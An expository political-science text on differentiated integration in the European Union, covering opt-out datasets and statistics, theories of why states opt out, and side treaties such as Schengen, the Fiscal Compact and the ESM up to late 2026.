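Schimmelfennig's conditions for lasting differentiation also include low externalities. He agrees with Kölliker that benefits that spill over to outsiders discourage states from taking part, and that costs imposed on outsiders push them to join. But Kölliker counts it as a success when outsiders join and unity returns, whereas Schimmelfennig is asking whether an uneven arrangement can last, so by his standard a club that everyone eventually joins is a short-lived case of differentiation.

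Some kinds of policy are unsuitable for differentiated integration, regardless of the numbers involved. Constitutional questions, such as the rule of law or the basic rules of the institutions, concern what membership means, and most people would regard exemptions from them as illegitimate. Redistributive policies fail because a scheme that shares risks or burdens needs likely contributors as well as likely recipients, and if participation is voluntary, the members with the lowest risks will leave.

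The last condition is how far integration has already gone. Where there is none, willing states can start without anyone's permission, and where it is shallow, outsiders have little to lose. Once a policy is deeply and uniformly integrated, the members have invested in it, and the EU's institutions defend its uniformity. A sceptical state can use its veto to extract an opt-out from a new policy, but it needs the consent of all the others to withdraw from an existing one.

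Schimmelfennig concludes that differentiated integration is better at starting new policies than at repairing old ones. When he wrote, around 2021, the only recent case in which members had successfully introduced new differentiation was Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework for closer defence cooperation among willing members, in a field where integration was still low. He set this against four crises in which politicians or academics proposed differentiation, or a government asked for it, and nothing came of it:

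| Crisis | Proposed differentiation | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Euro, from 2010 | A split between northern and southern members, or a fiscal union of only some of them | A split would be hugely costly. A northern fiscal union would be unnecessary and a southern one too weak |
| Asylum, 2015–16 | Voluntary sharing of asylum seekers | The states already receiving most of them would join, so their combined burden would not fall |
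| Brexit, 2015–16 | British limits on free movement and on benefits for EU migrants | Britain wanted less integration in the single market, and the other members feared that more states would ask for exceptions |
| Rule of law, from 2010 | Stricter monitoring among willing members | The governments whose conduct caused concern would stay out |

Several obstacles to differentiation coincided in the euro and asylum crises, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. The cost of a break-up was probably not decisive in both cases. Schimmelfennig cites an estimate that the end of Schengen would have cost at most 0.2 per cent of GDP a year, a hundredth of even the most optimistic forecast for the end of the euro, and the members still did not divide Schengen. In both crises, however, members were arguing about who should bear a burden, and a smaller group of volunteers could not have settled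 that argument.

The other two cases make it easier to tell which condition mattered. The British demands would not have shrunk the single market much, and Schimmelfennig classes the policy as neither constitutional nor redistributive, so the main obstacle was the depth of existing integration. The EU instead offered measures that any member could use under collective control. In the rule-of-law dispute, the obstacle was the type of policy. Numbers and externalities posed no difficulty, because courts in one country do not become less independent when courts in another do.

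This is still a small and one-sided sample. All four crises struck deeply integrated policies, so they can't be compared with a crisis in a less integrated one. Uniform solutions didn't do well either, since the members often agreed on little or nothing. The clearest success, the 2020 recovery fund, involved large transfers and included the members outside the euro, but it took a pandemic to bring it about.

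### When latecomers fall further behind

Uneven participation makes a policy easier to deepen because its strongest opponents have opted out. This helps the participating states but can make it harder for others to join. Christian Jensen and Jonathan Slapin modeled this in *Institutional hokey-pokey* (2012), assuming that member states prefer different levels of integration and decide by qualified majority. As Holzinger and Schimmelfennig summarize it, opt-outs change which state casts the decisive vote, and the policy then moves toward more integration.

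For example, suppose the five states now decide by simple majority instead of qualified majority, and 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 are the levels of integration they prefer. If all five vote on a common level, they settle on 6, the median state's preference. If the states that prefer 4 and 2 opt out, the remaining three settle on 8. The state that prefers 4 is then four steps from the common level instead of two. If it later joined, it could not bring the level back down, because the four members would split two against two.

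Unlike a free-rider, an outsider facing this obstacle may receive nothing from the insiders' cooperation and may want to take part, but the policy it could once have accepted is no longer available. Schimmelfennig and Winzen add that states on separate paths make separate investments, so changing course becomes harder each year. Institutions created for the insiders alone, such as the European Central Bank, are also likely to care less about uniformity.

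The model assumes that a state judges a policy only by how far the policy is from what the state wants. In Kölliker's theory, the same outsider would have a growing incentive to join, because each round of integration can make membership more valuable. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the policy. Common technical standards become more useful with every user, and a latecomer may not care much about their exact content. But each new power given to a common budget or police force gives a state that values its sovereignty another reason to stay out.

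The assumption that outsiders lose their influence is also too strict for the EU. According to Holzinger and Schimmelfennig, Rebecca Adler-Nissen found that the habit of seeking consensus kept Danish and British officials involved in policies covered by their opt-outs, and that both countries adopted some of the resulting legislation anyway. Such a state can stay close to the insiders' rules without formally joining, so it would have fewer rules left to adopt if it later gave up its opt-out.

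## How common opt-outs and exclusions are, and how long they last

Exemptions should end after some years if outsiders tend to join later, but accumulate if outsiders tend to fall further behind. Researchers in Konstanz and Zurich built two datasets that can be used to check this. According to Winzen, one of the researchers, EUDIFF1 covers the EU's treaties from 1952 to 2020, and EUDIFF2 covers its legislation from 1958 to 2018.

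### What counts as one differentiation

EUDIFF1 records whether each treaty article binds each member state in each year. Researchers then count a country's exemptions as a single differentiation if they concern the same policy and begin and end together. For example, *Eastern enlargement and differentiated integration* explains that a country outside the Schengen area has one differentiation, although more than 150 treaty articles regulate the area. Denmark's opt-out from monetary union, in place since 1993, is one differentiation, and Britain's was another. When the euro countries set up a permanent rescue fund by treaty in 2012, each member that stayed out acquired an additional differentiation, according to Schimmelfennig and Tekin in *Die differenzierte Integration und die Zukunft der Europäischen Union*.

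*Opting out from European Union legislation* (Duttle, Holzinger and colleagues, 2017) describes how coders compiled the EUDIFF2 dataset by reading through the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The main unit is the legislative act, which counts as differentiated if at least one member is exempt. A clause that any member could invoke is only a "potential" differentiation until a particular state obtains the exemption. Coders also checked later amendments and decisions, which mattered because only 38 per cent of exemptions date from the act's first adoption.

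A raw count is flawed because it grows with the EU. At the time of the Maastricht Treaty, 12 members cooperated in 28 policy areas. By the Lisbon Treaty of 2007, there were 27 members and 37 areas. If every pairing of a member with a policy area is an opportunity to differentiate, Maastricht offered 336 opportunities, and a treaty covering every area at the time of Lisbon would have offered 999. Ten opt-outs would be 3 per cent of the first total and 1 per cent of the second. Winzen and Schimmelfennig therefore count opportunities this way in *Explaining differentiation in European Union treaties*, leaving out any policy area that was not part of a given negotiation. For legislation, each act in force gives each member one opportunity per year.

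### How many there are

The choice of denominator changes the picture considerably, as the figures from InDivEU show:

| | Treaty articles, 2020 | Legislative acts, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,127 | 1,414 |
| With at least one exempt member | 388 (34.4%) | 204 (14.4%) |
| Share of opportunities used | 4.6% | 2.6% |

The figures for legislation imply that an average of about five of the 28 members at the time were exempt from each of the 204 acts. The share of opportunities is the better guide to how often a typical member is exempt from a typical rule. One could cite the 34.4 per cent to argue that the EU is fragmented, or the 2.6 per cent to argue that it is nearly uniform.

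Treaty exemptions were rare in the first decades. The enlargements of 1973, the 1980s and 1995 each raised the number for a few years before it fell back, though the opt-outs from the Maastricht and Amsterdam treaties stayed. The eastern enlargement raised it much further, to an all-time high in 2007, when Bulgaria and Romania joined. Schimmelfennig and Tekin put the base level since then at about six times what it was before 2004.

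As a share of the opportunities for them, differentiations from treaty articles peaked at 11.3 per cent in 2006 and had fallen by more than half by 2020. Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2020), in *Differentiated EU integration*, conclude that the number of differentiations has risen but has only kept pace with the growth in members, policies and laws.

Between 1958 and 2012, 752 of 4,456 new EU legislative acts (17 per cent) exempted at least one member state at some point, but only 2,052 of their 58,439 articles (3.5 per cent) did. The largest peak came in 1990, when German reunification extended EU law to the former East Germany immediately, without the years of preparation that candidate countries normally have. Germany received 98 new temporary exemptions, most of which expired after five years. Duttle and colleagues found other peaks around the enlargements of 1973 and 2004, but no systematic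 link between treaty revisions and exemptions in legislation.

### How long they last, and for whom

Most national opt-outs end after a few years, according to *Mapping Differentiated Integration*. For example, the eastern countries that joined the EU in 2004 each started with the same six treaty differentiations, except Slovenia, which had five. Four excluded them from the euro, from Schengen, and from full freedom for their workers and their service providers in the rest of the EU. The other two were exemptions that let them subsidize certain industries and restrict foreigners from buying land. By 2013, the only ones left were some of the land restrictions and some countries' exclusion from the euro.

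Estimates for the whole EU differ. CORDIS's *Charting the many paths to integration with the EU* reports that two thirds of all differentiations have expired. InDivEU, using the data on legislation, classes 45.0 per cent as permanent, 19.6 per cent as temporary from the outset and 35.3 per cent as having expired although they were not designed to be temporary. The 45 per cent figure is too high because it includes recent exemptions that will probably end.

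Separating differentiations by origin is more useful. By early 2023, almost 90 per cent of those that came from enlargement had ended, while more than 40 per cent of those that came from new treaty powers over core state functions were still active. Schimmelfennig and Tekin call the second kind permanent. That is a little strong, because more than half may have ended, some only because Britain left the EU.

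A few countries hold most of the lasting opt-outs. *Mapping Differentiated Integration* finds that a small and stable periphery formed around Denmark and the United Kingdom. Schimmelfennig and Tekin describe three tiers that have existed since the 1990s: a core with few or no exemptions, a middle group of recent entrants and countries outside one or two policies, and a third tier of Denmark and the United Kingdom, with opt-outs from several. Britain accounted for a seventh of all active treaty differentiations before it left the EU. In legislation, Belgium and the Netherlands obtained fewer than two new exemptions a year on average, while Britain and Denmark obtained five or more. Ireland and Cyprus also have high levels of legislative exemptions.

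In the terms introduced earlier, differentiation has been mostly multi-speed in the single market and has produced tiers in core state powers. Sources disagree on whether there are also menus. *Mapping Differentiated Integration* finds no sign of them, whereas InDivEU argues that neither tiers nor menus fit the EU and describes it instead as a "soft-core Europe" of partly overlapping groups. Ireland uses the euro but stays out of Schengen, and Sweden does the reverse, so there is at least some à la carte integration. But most members take part in both, and such cases are too few to amount to a menu for everyone.

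### Who opts out and who is kept out

Winzen and Schimmelfennig studied what makes a country more likely to get an exemption from EU rules. They examined treaties from Maastricht to Croatia's accession in 2013, and analysed treaty revisions separately from accessions. In revisions, existing members used 73 of 1,654 opportunities for an exemption, about 4 per cent. At accession, new members received different treatment in 88 of 420 cases, or 21 per cent.

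The two main explanations they tested were national identity and wealth. They measured identity as the percentage of people in each country who told pollsters they felt exclusively national and not European, minus the EU average, and wealth as GDP per person. They used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

The regressions for treaty revisions covered only core state powers, because all the opt-outs from revisions were in that area. They also covered only the 12 states that were members at the time of Maastricht, because later entrants already had exclusions from their accession. Moving from the weakest to the strongest national identity raised the probability of an opt-out by about 15 percentage points, though the true effect could be slightly under ten. The effect survived when the researchers removed each country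 in turn. This check matters because, with only 12 countries, one or two unusual ones such as Britain and Denmark could easily produce a result like this. Richer countries also appeared somewhat more likely to opt out, but that finding disappeared in several checks.

At accession, wealth matters more, and national identity does not help explain exclusions. The poorest newcomers were about 20 percentage points more likely than the richest to be outside some part of a market policy. For core state powers, the gap was about 10 points. If anything, newcomers with strong national identities took part more fully in core state powers. This pattern fits the difference in bargaining power between members and candidates.

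But the evidence on wealth is much weaker than the evidence on identity. Sixteen countries joined in four rounds, and those in the same round got nearly the same terms. Most of the contrast is between Austria, Finland and Sweden, which joined in 1995, and the mainly eastern countries that joined from 2004. The two groups differ in wealth, but also in administrative capacity and in how much EU law existed when they joined. The effect of wealth was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the similarity of countries within a round.

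### How one opt-out leads to another

In *Report on the dynamics of differentiated integration*, Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2020) give what looks like a rival explanation. They found that earlier differentiation makes later differentiation more likely (path dependence). The more opt-outs a policy area already had, the more new ones appeared when members next reformed the treaties, even after controlling for other causes. Treaty opt-outs also led to exemptions in legislation, but only in core state powers, where they were the most important factor.

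National identity can influence which countries first opt out, and path dependence can then keep them out. Suppose ten countries with strong national identities and ten with weak ones decide whether to join a common currency. Four of the first group and one of the second stay out. The same five countries then stay out of three later treaties reforming the currency, while everyone else takes part. That makes 20 opt-outs in all. A country's earlier absence perfectly predicts the 15 later ones, but countries with strong national identities still account for 16 of the 20 because identity influenced who stayed out initially.

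An existing opt-out can lead to another, as with the 2012 treaty that set up the euro rescue fund. Britain and Denmark had opted out of the euro twenty years earlier, and Winzen and Schimmelfennig remark that it was hard to imagine either of them joining the fund. Existing opt-outs matter in their regressions, but identity still raises the probability of an opt-out among countries with the same record in that policy.

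In their later comparison of theories, Schimmelfennig and Winzen combined wealth, identity, core state powers, Eurosceptic governments and earlier opt-outs in one model of treaty reforms from 1992 to 2016. At its more lenient settings, the model identified around 60 per cent of actual opt-outs, considerably more than any single theory did. Distance from average EU wealth also mattered in this model, partly because it includes eastern members that were still outside the euro when the euro's rules changed. They also point out that precedent cannot, by definition, explain a first opt-out. Earlier limits do not always lead to later ones either. Every country that joined in 2004 or later faced limits on the free movement of its workers, but those limits expired without leading to further ones in the Lisbon Treaty.

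Some of the path dependence comes from the counting rules. A country without the euro has little use for a new treaty on how to run it, but each such treaty adds to the country's total, so the total can rise without any new disagreement. During the euro crisis, the gap also widened in substance. The euro countries took on large financial commitments and gave common institutions more control, through reforms that the other members refused or could not join. But a crisis does not have this effect by itself. Schimmelfennig and Winzen argue in *Cascading opt-outs?* that existing divisions spread when members respond to a crisis with new treaties or laws.

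### The count since Brexit

By early 2023 the number of active treaty differentiations had fallen to 61, the lowest since the eastern enlargement. Britain's had lapsed when it left the EU, and Croatia had just joined both the euro and Schengen. Denmark had given up its defence opt-out after a referendum in June 2022. The eastern members' transitional arrangements had been expiring for years, and few new differentiations replaced them because no country had joined since 2013 and the last treaty to deepen integration dated from the aftermath of the euro crisis.

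Schimmelfennig and Tekin expected a further slight decline, for instance if Bulgaria and Romania entered Schengen. Both have since joined, and Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, so the number is probably lower today. Euro membership is now the main division between member states, and Denmark is the only country left in the outermost tier. A new enlargement would temporarily reverse the decline. Ukraine and Moldova became official candidates in 2022, and if they or the western Balkan countries join, there would be many new temporary exclusions, judging by past enlargements.

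### What the numbers leave out

The datasets give every differentiation the same weight. Duttle and colleagues acknowledge that an opt-out from monetary union may matter far more than an exemption from a rule on declaring the types of waste being taken to a dump. They decided against weighting because any weights would probably introduce bias. The total would therefore fall from 70 to 61 whether nine minor transition periods ended or nine countries joined the euro.

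Legal status can also differ from what a country does in practice. Denmark remains formally outside the euro and much of justice policy, yet it ties its currency to the euro through the European exchange-rate mechanism, belongs to Schengen and has a cooperation agreement with Europol, the EU's police agency. Genschel, Jachtenfuchs and Migliorati (2022) argue in *Differentiated integration as symbolic politics?* that countries that opt out of a policy often have strong reasons to rejoin it in practice, and that participating countries have good reasons to help them. The datasets also omit non-compliance, which is in effect an informal opt-out.

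An exclusion can also turn into something like an opt-out without any change in a country's legal position. The other members at first kept the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland out of the euro, but the three countries later became reluctant to join. Having few exemptions can also be a bad sign for a country. After 2004, the eastern members had fewer exemptions from EU legislation than Greece, Portugal and Spain, the older members most like them. *Eastern enlargement and differentiated integration* interprets this as indirect discrimination, because poorer countries with more heavy industry would normally have needed more exemptions.

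EUDIFF1 includes six side treaties and similar agreements outside EU law, but EU members have concluded many others. *Datasets on legal integration and differentiation in the EU (1958-2020)* (Chiocchetti, 2023) added a third dataset to track them.

These counts are least useful for learning what members would have done if uniform rules had been the only option, because the datasets contain only treaties and laws that members adopted. They show division when a sceptical government opts out of a strong rule but perfect unity when it forces the others to accept a weak rule for everyone, even though the first outcome involves more integration. Schimmelfennig and Tekin believe, for instance, that without exemptions richer members would probably at least have delayed the southern and eastern enlargements. InDivEU observes that testing such claims would require studying reforms that governments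 proposed but never agreed on.

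## Schengen, the ESM and the Fiscal Compact as treaties among some members

The datasets count a side treaty as one more differentiation, but the governments that sign it use it to act without the members that object. EU members are still states under international law, so they may conclude treaties with one another. They have concluded hundreds since the 1950s, on subjects such as tax, the environment and education. De Witte (2019), in *The Law as Tool and Constraint of Differentiated Integration*, notes that such treaties become a real alternative to EU law when a group uses them to move integration forward against other members' opposition. The main examples are the Schengen agreements on open borders and two treaties from the euro crisis. One created the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), a rescue fund for euro countries, and the other, the Fiscal Compact, commits its parties to balanced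 budgets.

The signatories of a side treaty avoid the objectors' veto and choose their partners. By contrast, enhanced cooperation, which lets nine or more members adopt EU law that binds only themselves, allows any other member to join later. A side treaty can also cover matters outside the EU's powers, admit non-EU countries, and draw on national budgets much larger than the EU's.

In return, the signatories have to organize their own negotiations, and the Court of Justice cannot review the decisions of the bodies they create. Parliaments also lose influence because, as Peers (2013) points out in *Towards a New Form of EU Law*, governments avoid the convention at which national and European parliamentarians might discuss a treaty amendment. National parliaments still vote on ratification, but they can only accept or reject the finished text.

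The Court of Justice has enforced the rule that side treaties must respect EU law. In 2006 it ruled against Spain, which had relied on an alert in the Schengen database to refuse entry to two non-EU nationals married to EU citizens. In *Achmea* (2018), the Court objected to an investment treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia because it sent disputes that might involve EU law to arbitrators outside the EU's court system.

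### Schengen from 1985 to 1999

In early 1984, lorry drivers blocked Alpine roads to protest against border delays. That summer, France and Germany agreed to relax the checks between them, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which had already abolished checks among themselves, joined the plan. The five countries, half of the Community's ten members at the time (Koenig, 2015, *A Differentiated View of Differentiated Integration*), signed an agreement on 14 June 1985 near the Luxembourg village of Schengen. The British government wanted to keep its border checks and could have stopped the project if it had gone through a Community procedure that required unanimity.

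The 1985 agreement was mainly a promise to abolish checks gradually. The same five governments settled the conditions in a much longer convention, signed on 19 June 1990. Without internal checks, a traveller could enter through the member with the weakest border controls and then move freely to the others, so the convention set common standards for external borders and common rules on short-stay visas. It also provided for police cooperation, a shared database of wanted people and of foreigners to be refused entry, and rules on which country had to examine an asylum claim. Checks ended in March 1995 among seven countries, the five founders plus Spain and Portugal.

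Schengen's founders showed that a small group could attract others. Outsiders had to accept rules that the founders had written for themselves or lose passport-free travel. This choice led Italy to sign in 1990, Spain and Portugal in 1991 and Greece in 1992. To comply with the rules, Spain began to require visas from Moroccans in 1991, although many had long come to work there without one.

Denmark, Sweden and Finland had shared a passport union with Norway and Iceland since the 1950s. If they had joined Schengen without Norway and Iceland, which were not in the EU, they would have had to guard their borders with both countries. The Schengen members therefore let Norway and Iceland take part, with a voice in discussions but no vote on the rules. Including them would have been harder under an EU procedure open only to members.

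The Amsterdam Treaty, which EU governments signed in October 1997, brought Schengen into EU law from 1 May 1999. The Council replaced the committee of ministers that had run Schengen, and the existing rules, known as the Schengen *acquis*, became EU rules. By then 13 of the 15 EU members had signed up to Schengen, while Britain and Ireland stayed out. Those two could have vetoed the Amsterdam Treaty, and De Witte describes their new opt-outs as a concession made in return for bringing Schengen in. Burk and Leuffen, in *Studying differentiated integration*, regard Schengen as the start of a period of more permanent differentiation in the treaties.

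### Different terms for Britain, Ireland and the newcomers

Britain wanted to keep checking passports at its ports and airports. Ireland has a passport-free area with Britain, so if it had joined Schengen alone, it would have had to set up checks on the border with Northern Ireland. Under the European Union's *Protocol (No 19) on the Schengen acquis*, either country could ask at any time to take part in some or all of the rules, but the participating members had to agree unanimously. In May 2000 the Council accepted a British request to join parts of the system, mostly police and judicial cooperation, while Britain kept its border checks.

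The arrangement left open whether Britain could join new measures that built on parts of Schengen it had not accepted. In February 2004 Britain told the Council it wanted to take part in the regulation setting up Frontex, the EU's border agency, and in May it asked to join common standards for biometric passports. The Council refused both times and adopted the regulations without Britain, which went to court.

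Britain argued that the protocol's article on existing rules required a unanimous vote for participation, while its separate article on new measures mentioned only a notification. As a fallback, Britain proposed distinguishing "Schengen-integral" measures, such as amendments to existing rules, from "Schengen-related" ones that an outsider could join without endangering the system. According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 18 December 2007* (2007), Ireland and Slovakia supported Britain, and Slovakia argued that the Council had to prove British participation would do harm. Spain, the Netherlands and the Commission supported the Council. The Council replied that, under the British reading, a state that failed to win the unanimous vote on a set of rules could then enter through any measure that developed them.

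The judges sided with the Council in both cases, C-77/05 on Frontex and C-137/05 on passports. They reasoned that a measure building on Schengen has to be consistent with the rules it develops, so a state must first have accepted those rules. Britain and Ireland could therefore join new measures only in areas of Schengen to which its members had already admitted them (Court of Justice, 2007). The members did not have to show that British participation would do any damage. Despite the exclusion, Frontex could still organize joint work with British and Irish border guards, but Britain had no vote on what the agency did.

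The current protocol allows Britain or Ireland to stay out of a new measure in an area it has joined. The Council may then remove that country from the related rules, but only as far as necessary for the system to work, and it must keep as much of the country's participation as possible. A state with a partial opt-out therefore risks losing some of its existing participation whenever it declines to follow an update to the rules.

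Countries that joined the EU later had no such choice. Under the same protocol, every candidate must accept the whole of Schengen, including measures adopted since 1999. According to *Adoption of the Schengen and the Justice and Home Affairs Acquis*, this rule is usually read as ruling out both partial participation and transition periods. New members must still wait for the main benefit, the end of checks at their internal borders. According to EUR-Lex's summary *Schengen Agreement and Schengen Implementing Convention*, the rules bind them on accession, though some apply only later, and the checks end only after an evaluation and a separate Council decision.

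### Bulgaria, Romania and Cyprus

The separate decision on Schengen entry gave each existing member a veto over Bulgaria and Romania, which joined the EU in 2007. By June 2011 the other members had found that both countries met the technical conditions, but that September the Netherlands and Finland blocked their entry, citing corruption and weak courts. These problems were real, and a corrupt border guard is a risk for everyone inside the Schengen area, but the technical evaluation had not covered them.

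The objections to admitting Bulgaria and Romania to Schengen changed over the years. In December 2022 the members admitted Croatia, which had joined the EU six years after those two countries. At the same meeting Austria vetoed both Bulgaria and Romania, arguing that too many irregular migrants were reaching it through the Balkans, and the Netherlands still opposed Bulgaria. Austria relented in stages, so checks on air and sea travel ended in March 2024 and checks at land borders on 1 January 2025, more than thirteen years after both countries were found to meet the technical criteria.

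During those years the two countries' lorries and travellers queued at border checks, even though both countries applied Schengen's standards at their outer borders, which benefited existing members. Those members had little reason to hurry, because delay mostly hurt the two countries outside. Members' governments could also use the veto to show voters that they were acting on migration, even though keeping passport checks in place did not change who crossed the EU's outer border.

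Cyprus, which joined the EU in 2004, has waited even longer, and the island's division complicates control of its border. Its entry still needs the agreement of every existing Schengen member. On 1 December 2026 the Commission announced that Cyprus had met the requirements and urged governments to approve its entry "as soon as possible", according to Euronews' *Brussels greenlights Cyprus bid to join Schengen* (2026).

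### Border checks in 2026

A Schengen member can reintroduce checks at its own internal borders much more easily than a joining state can have them removed. The member must face a serious threat to public policy or internal security and must notify the Commission and the other members, but it does not need their permission. According to the European Commission's *Temporary Reintroduction of Border Control*, checks against a foreseeable threat may last six months at a time and normally no more than two years in total, though a government can extend them to three years in a "major exceptional situation".

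Governments have used this power so often that checks are no longer exceptional in parts of the area. France has had them since the Paris attacks of November 2015 and has renewed them again until April 2027 (Brémont, *Contrôles aux frontières Schengen prolongés en France*, 2026). Germany has checked all its land borders since September 2024 and plans to continue until at least mid-March 2027 (Tageblatt, *Dobrindt will Grenzkontrollen bis mindestens Mitte März*, 2026). In August 2026 Italy introduced checks after a large movement of migrants in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, and a week later Spain introduced checks on travel from Italy. The Spanish notice was the 500th in the Commission's list, *Member States’ notifications of the temporary reintroduction of border control* (2026).

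The Commission can assess these decisions but has been reluctant to confront the governments that make them. In June 2026 it issued opinions on nine countries, including Germany, France and Italy, and recommended that they work towards lifting their border checks. It accepted that their concerns were genuine, but found that most of the checks were selective and similar to ordinary police checks, and that police checks could replace them fairly easily, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues opinions on temporary internal border controls in Schengen Area* (2026). Eight countries still had border checks in November, according to 24 Канал's *В цих 7 країнах Шенгенської зони досі проводять перевірки на кордоні* (2026).

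Schengen's internal borders remain largely open despite selective checks. About 3.5 million people cross them every day, and almost 1.7 million live in one country and work in another, according to The Local's *Which European countries have reintroduced Schengen border checks* (2025). Still, existing members have given themselves a flexibility that they deny to candidates. A member government can suspend part of the agreement for years, and legal datasets of opt-outs will not include the suspension.

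### The British refusal and the Fiscal Compact

Governments returned to side treaties during the euro crisis, even though enhanced cooperation had seemed to make them unnecessary after Schengen entered EU law. In December 2011 most EU leaders wanted to write stricter budget rules into the EU treaties. The British prime minister, David Cameron, asked for guarantees for Britain's financial industry in return, and the others refused.

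When a British government rejected common social policy at Maastricht in 1991, the other members secured its consent to the treaty with an opt-out. Peers explains that this would not have worked in 2011 because the new rules were for euro countries, so Britain had nothing to opt out of. It was using its veto over other countries' plans to obtain something else. The others went ahead without Britain, and in March 2012 all members except Britain and the Czech Republic signed the Treaty on Stability, Coordination and Governance, which contains the Fiscal Compact and is usually called by that name.

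The parties to the Fiscal Compact agreed to write a balanced-budget rule into national law. For most countries, the rule limited the structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the economic cycle) to 0.5 per cent of national income, with an automatic correction if they exceeded it. The euro countries also promised to support the Commission when it proposed action against one of them for an excessive deficit, unless a qualified majority of them opposed it. This changed in practice how they would vote in an EU institution, without amending the EU treaties. In Peers's view, the treaty amounted to a change in the EU's primary law that not all members had approved.

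The signatories also gave up their individual vetoes by letting the Fiscal Compact take effect once 12 of the then 17 euro countries had ratified it. It took effect on 1 January 2013, although Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Malta had still not ratified it seven weeks later. Irish voters had held up the EU's Lisbon Treaty for every member by rejecting it in 2008, but their 2012 referendum on the Fiscal Compact could decide only whether Ireland would take part.

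Countries also had a strong reason to ratify the Fiscal Compact, because from March 2013 new ESM rescue loans were available only to those that had done so. The signatories had tied a rule that many governments disliked to a benefit they could withhold from countries that did not ratify. Ireland, which was then relying on rescue loans, approved the treaty by about three to two.

### Votes by capital in the ESM

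The euro countries set up a temporary rescue fund in 2010 and replaced it with the permanent ESM. They used a treaty partly because the EU budget was far too small to calm financial markets. The ESM borrows against capital that its members have paid in or promised, about €700 billion in total, and lends with conditions to members in difficulty. It started in September 2012 with 16 countries, and Estonia joined a week later.

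Each country's vote is proportional to the capital it has subscribed. Germany holds a little over a quarter, France about a fifth and Italy somewhat less. Bulgaria, the newest member, subscribed about €5.3 billion, or less than 1 per cent of the total, according to Radiocor's *Mes*. The weights matter less in normal times, because the most important decisions, such as granting a loan, require "mutual agreement", which any country can block by voting against but not by abstaining.

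The voting weights matter because of the emergency procedure. If the Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that failing to act quickly would threaten the stability of the euro area, 85 per cent of the votes cast is enough to grant a loan. Germany, France and Italy can each block a loan alone under this rule, but Bulgaria cannot. The governments added the procedure when they revised the treaty in February 2012, a few months after the Slovak parliament had briefly held up an enlargement of the temporary fund that all the other euro countries had approved.

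The third crisis treaty, signed in May 2014, deals with failing banks. An EU regulation created a Single Resolution Fund, to which banks contribute so that taxpayers need not pay for winding up those that fail. Germany doubted that the EU could use an ordinary law to spend money collected from banks in one country on a bank in another. All members except Britain and Sweden therefore signed a separate agreement on transferring the contributions to the fund and pooling them over eight years. The regulation and the agreement depend on each other, although only the regulation is EU law.

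### What the *Pringle* ruling allows

Thomas Pringle, an independent member of the Irish parliament, challenged Ireland's participation in the ESM, and the case reached the Court of Justice. He argued, among other things, that the EU treaties forbid members to take over one another's debts and that governments could not simply use the EU's institutions for the ESM. The ESM relies on the Commission to negotiate loan conditions and check that borrowers meet them, on the European Central Bank for advice, and on the Court to settle disputes between members.

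In November 2012 the Court rejected all his objections. It classed the ESM as economic policy, where members keep their own powers, not monetary policy, which belongs to the EU alone. It found that lending to a country does not mean taking over its debts, as long as the country remains liable to its creditors and the loan conditions push it towards sound budgets. Governments had agreed to add a sentence to the EU treaties expressly permitting such a fund. The Court approved the amendment but, as Peers notes, held that the euro countries could have gone ahead without it.

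In *Pringle*, the Court built on a 1993 case about aid to Bangladesh, in which it had let governments entrust the Commission with coordinating money they gave jointly outside the Community budget. After *Pringle*, a group of member states may give tasks to the Commission and the European Central Bank if those tasks do not change the essential character of the powers these institutions have under the EU treaties. This reduces one of the main drawbacks of a side treaty. The Schengen states had to build their own committee, whereas the ESM's members could use experienced officials from the start. *Treaties between EU member states as quasi-instruments of EU law* (De Witte and Martinelli, 2018) calls such treaties "quasi-instruments" because they are so closely tied to how the EU works.

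The ruling did less to protect people affected by rescue loans. The Court held that governments were not implementing EU law when they set up the ESM, so the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights did not apply to them. In the 2016 *Ledra* case, it partly closed this gap by ruling that the Commission must respect the Charter even when it works for the ESM.

### The ESM reform that Italy has not ratified

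In 2021 the ESM's members signed an amendment to its treaty that would let the ESM lend to the Single Resolution Fund if a banking crisis used up the fund's own money. Bonini (2026), in *ESM*, puts this backstop at about €80 billion, and governments had planned to have it ready by January 2022. The reform would also change the terms of precautionary credit lines, which are meant for countries with sound finances. Buti and Vignali (2026), in *Italy Should Ratify the ESM While it Still Can*, expect these credit lines to come without the intrusive conditions attached to earlier rescues.

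Every party has to ratify the amendment, and only Italy has not. Its parliament voted it down in December 2023. The government's parties had long campaigned against the ESM, which many Italians associate with the austerity imposed on Greece. By May 2026 the other countries had stopped pressing Italy until after its 2027 election, according to Bonini. In November the ESM's managing director again called for ratification, but Radiocor saw no sign that Italy intended to comply.

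The ESM still operates under its old treaty, which lacks insurance against a large banking crisis. In June, the president of the Eurogroup, the group of euro countries' finance ministers, called the delay a missed opportunity. Arnal (2026), in *Beyond the deadlock*, considers the resolution fund well capitalized at present, but it has no common public money behind it.

The euro countries used a side treaty, which countries outside the group could not veto. Buti and Vignali still see this as an advantage, because Hungary and the Czech Republic could not obstruct ESM loans for Ukraine. But each euro country can veto changes to the treaty. A threshold below unanimity would have helped only if it were very low. The original ESM treaty took effect once countries with 90 per cent of the capital had ratified it, and Italy alone holds more than 10 per cent, so Italy could have blocked changes under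 that rule too. The others could start a new backstop without Italy, but it would lack the euro area's third-largest contributor and would not cover one of the area's largest banking systems.

### Why Schengen became EU law and the ESM did not

In December 2017 the Commission tried to bring the Fiscal Compact and the ESM into EU law, as had been done with Schengen. It proposed a directive containing the Compact's main budget rules and a regulation turning the ESM into an EU body called the European Monetary Fund. Governments accepted neither proposal and chose instead to give the ESM more tasks under its own treaty.

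| Treaty | First signatories | Needed to take effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schengen Convention, 1990 | 5 of 12 members | All 5 | EU law since 1999 |
| Fiscal Compact, 2012 | 25 of 27 | 12 euro countries | Still a treaty, with similar budget rules in EU law since 2024 |
| ESM treaty, 2012 | 17 of 27 | 90 per cent of the capital | Outside EU law, with its reform blocked |
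| Resolution fund agreement, 2014 | 26 of 28 | 90 per cent of participants' weighted votes | Outside EU law |

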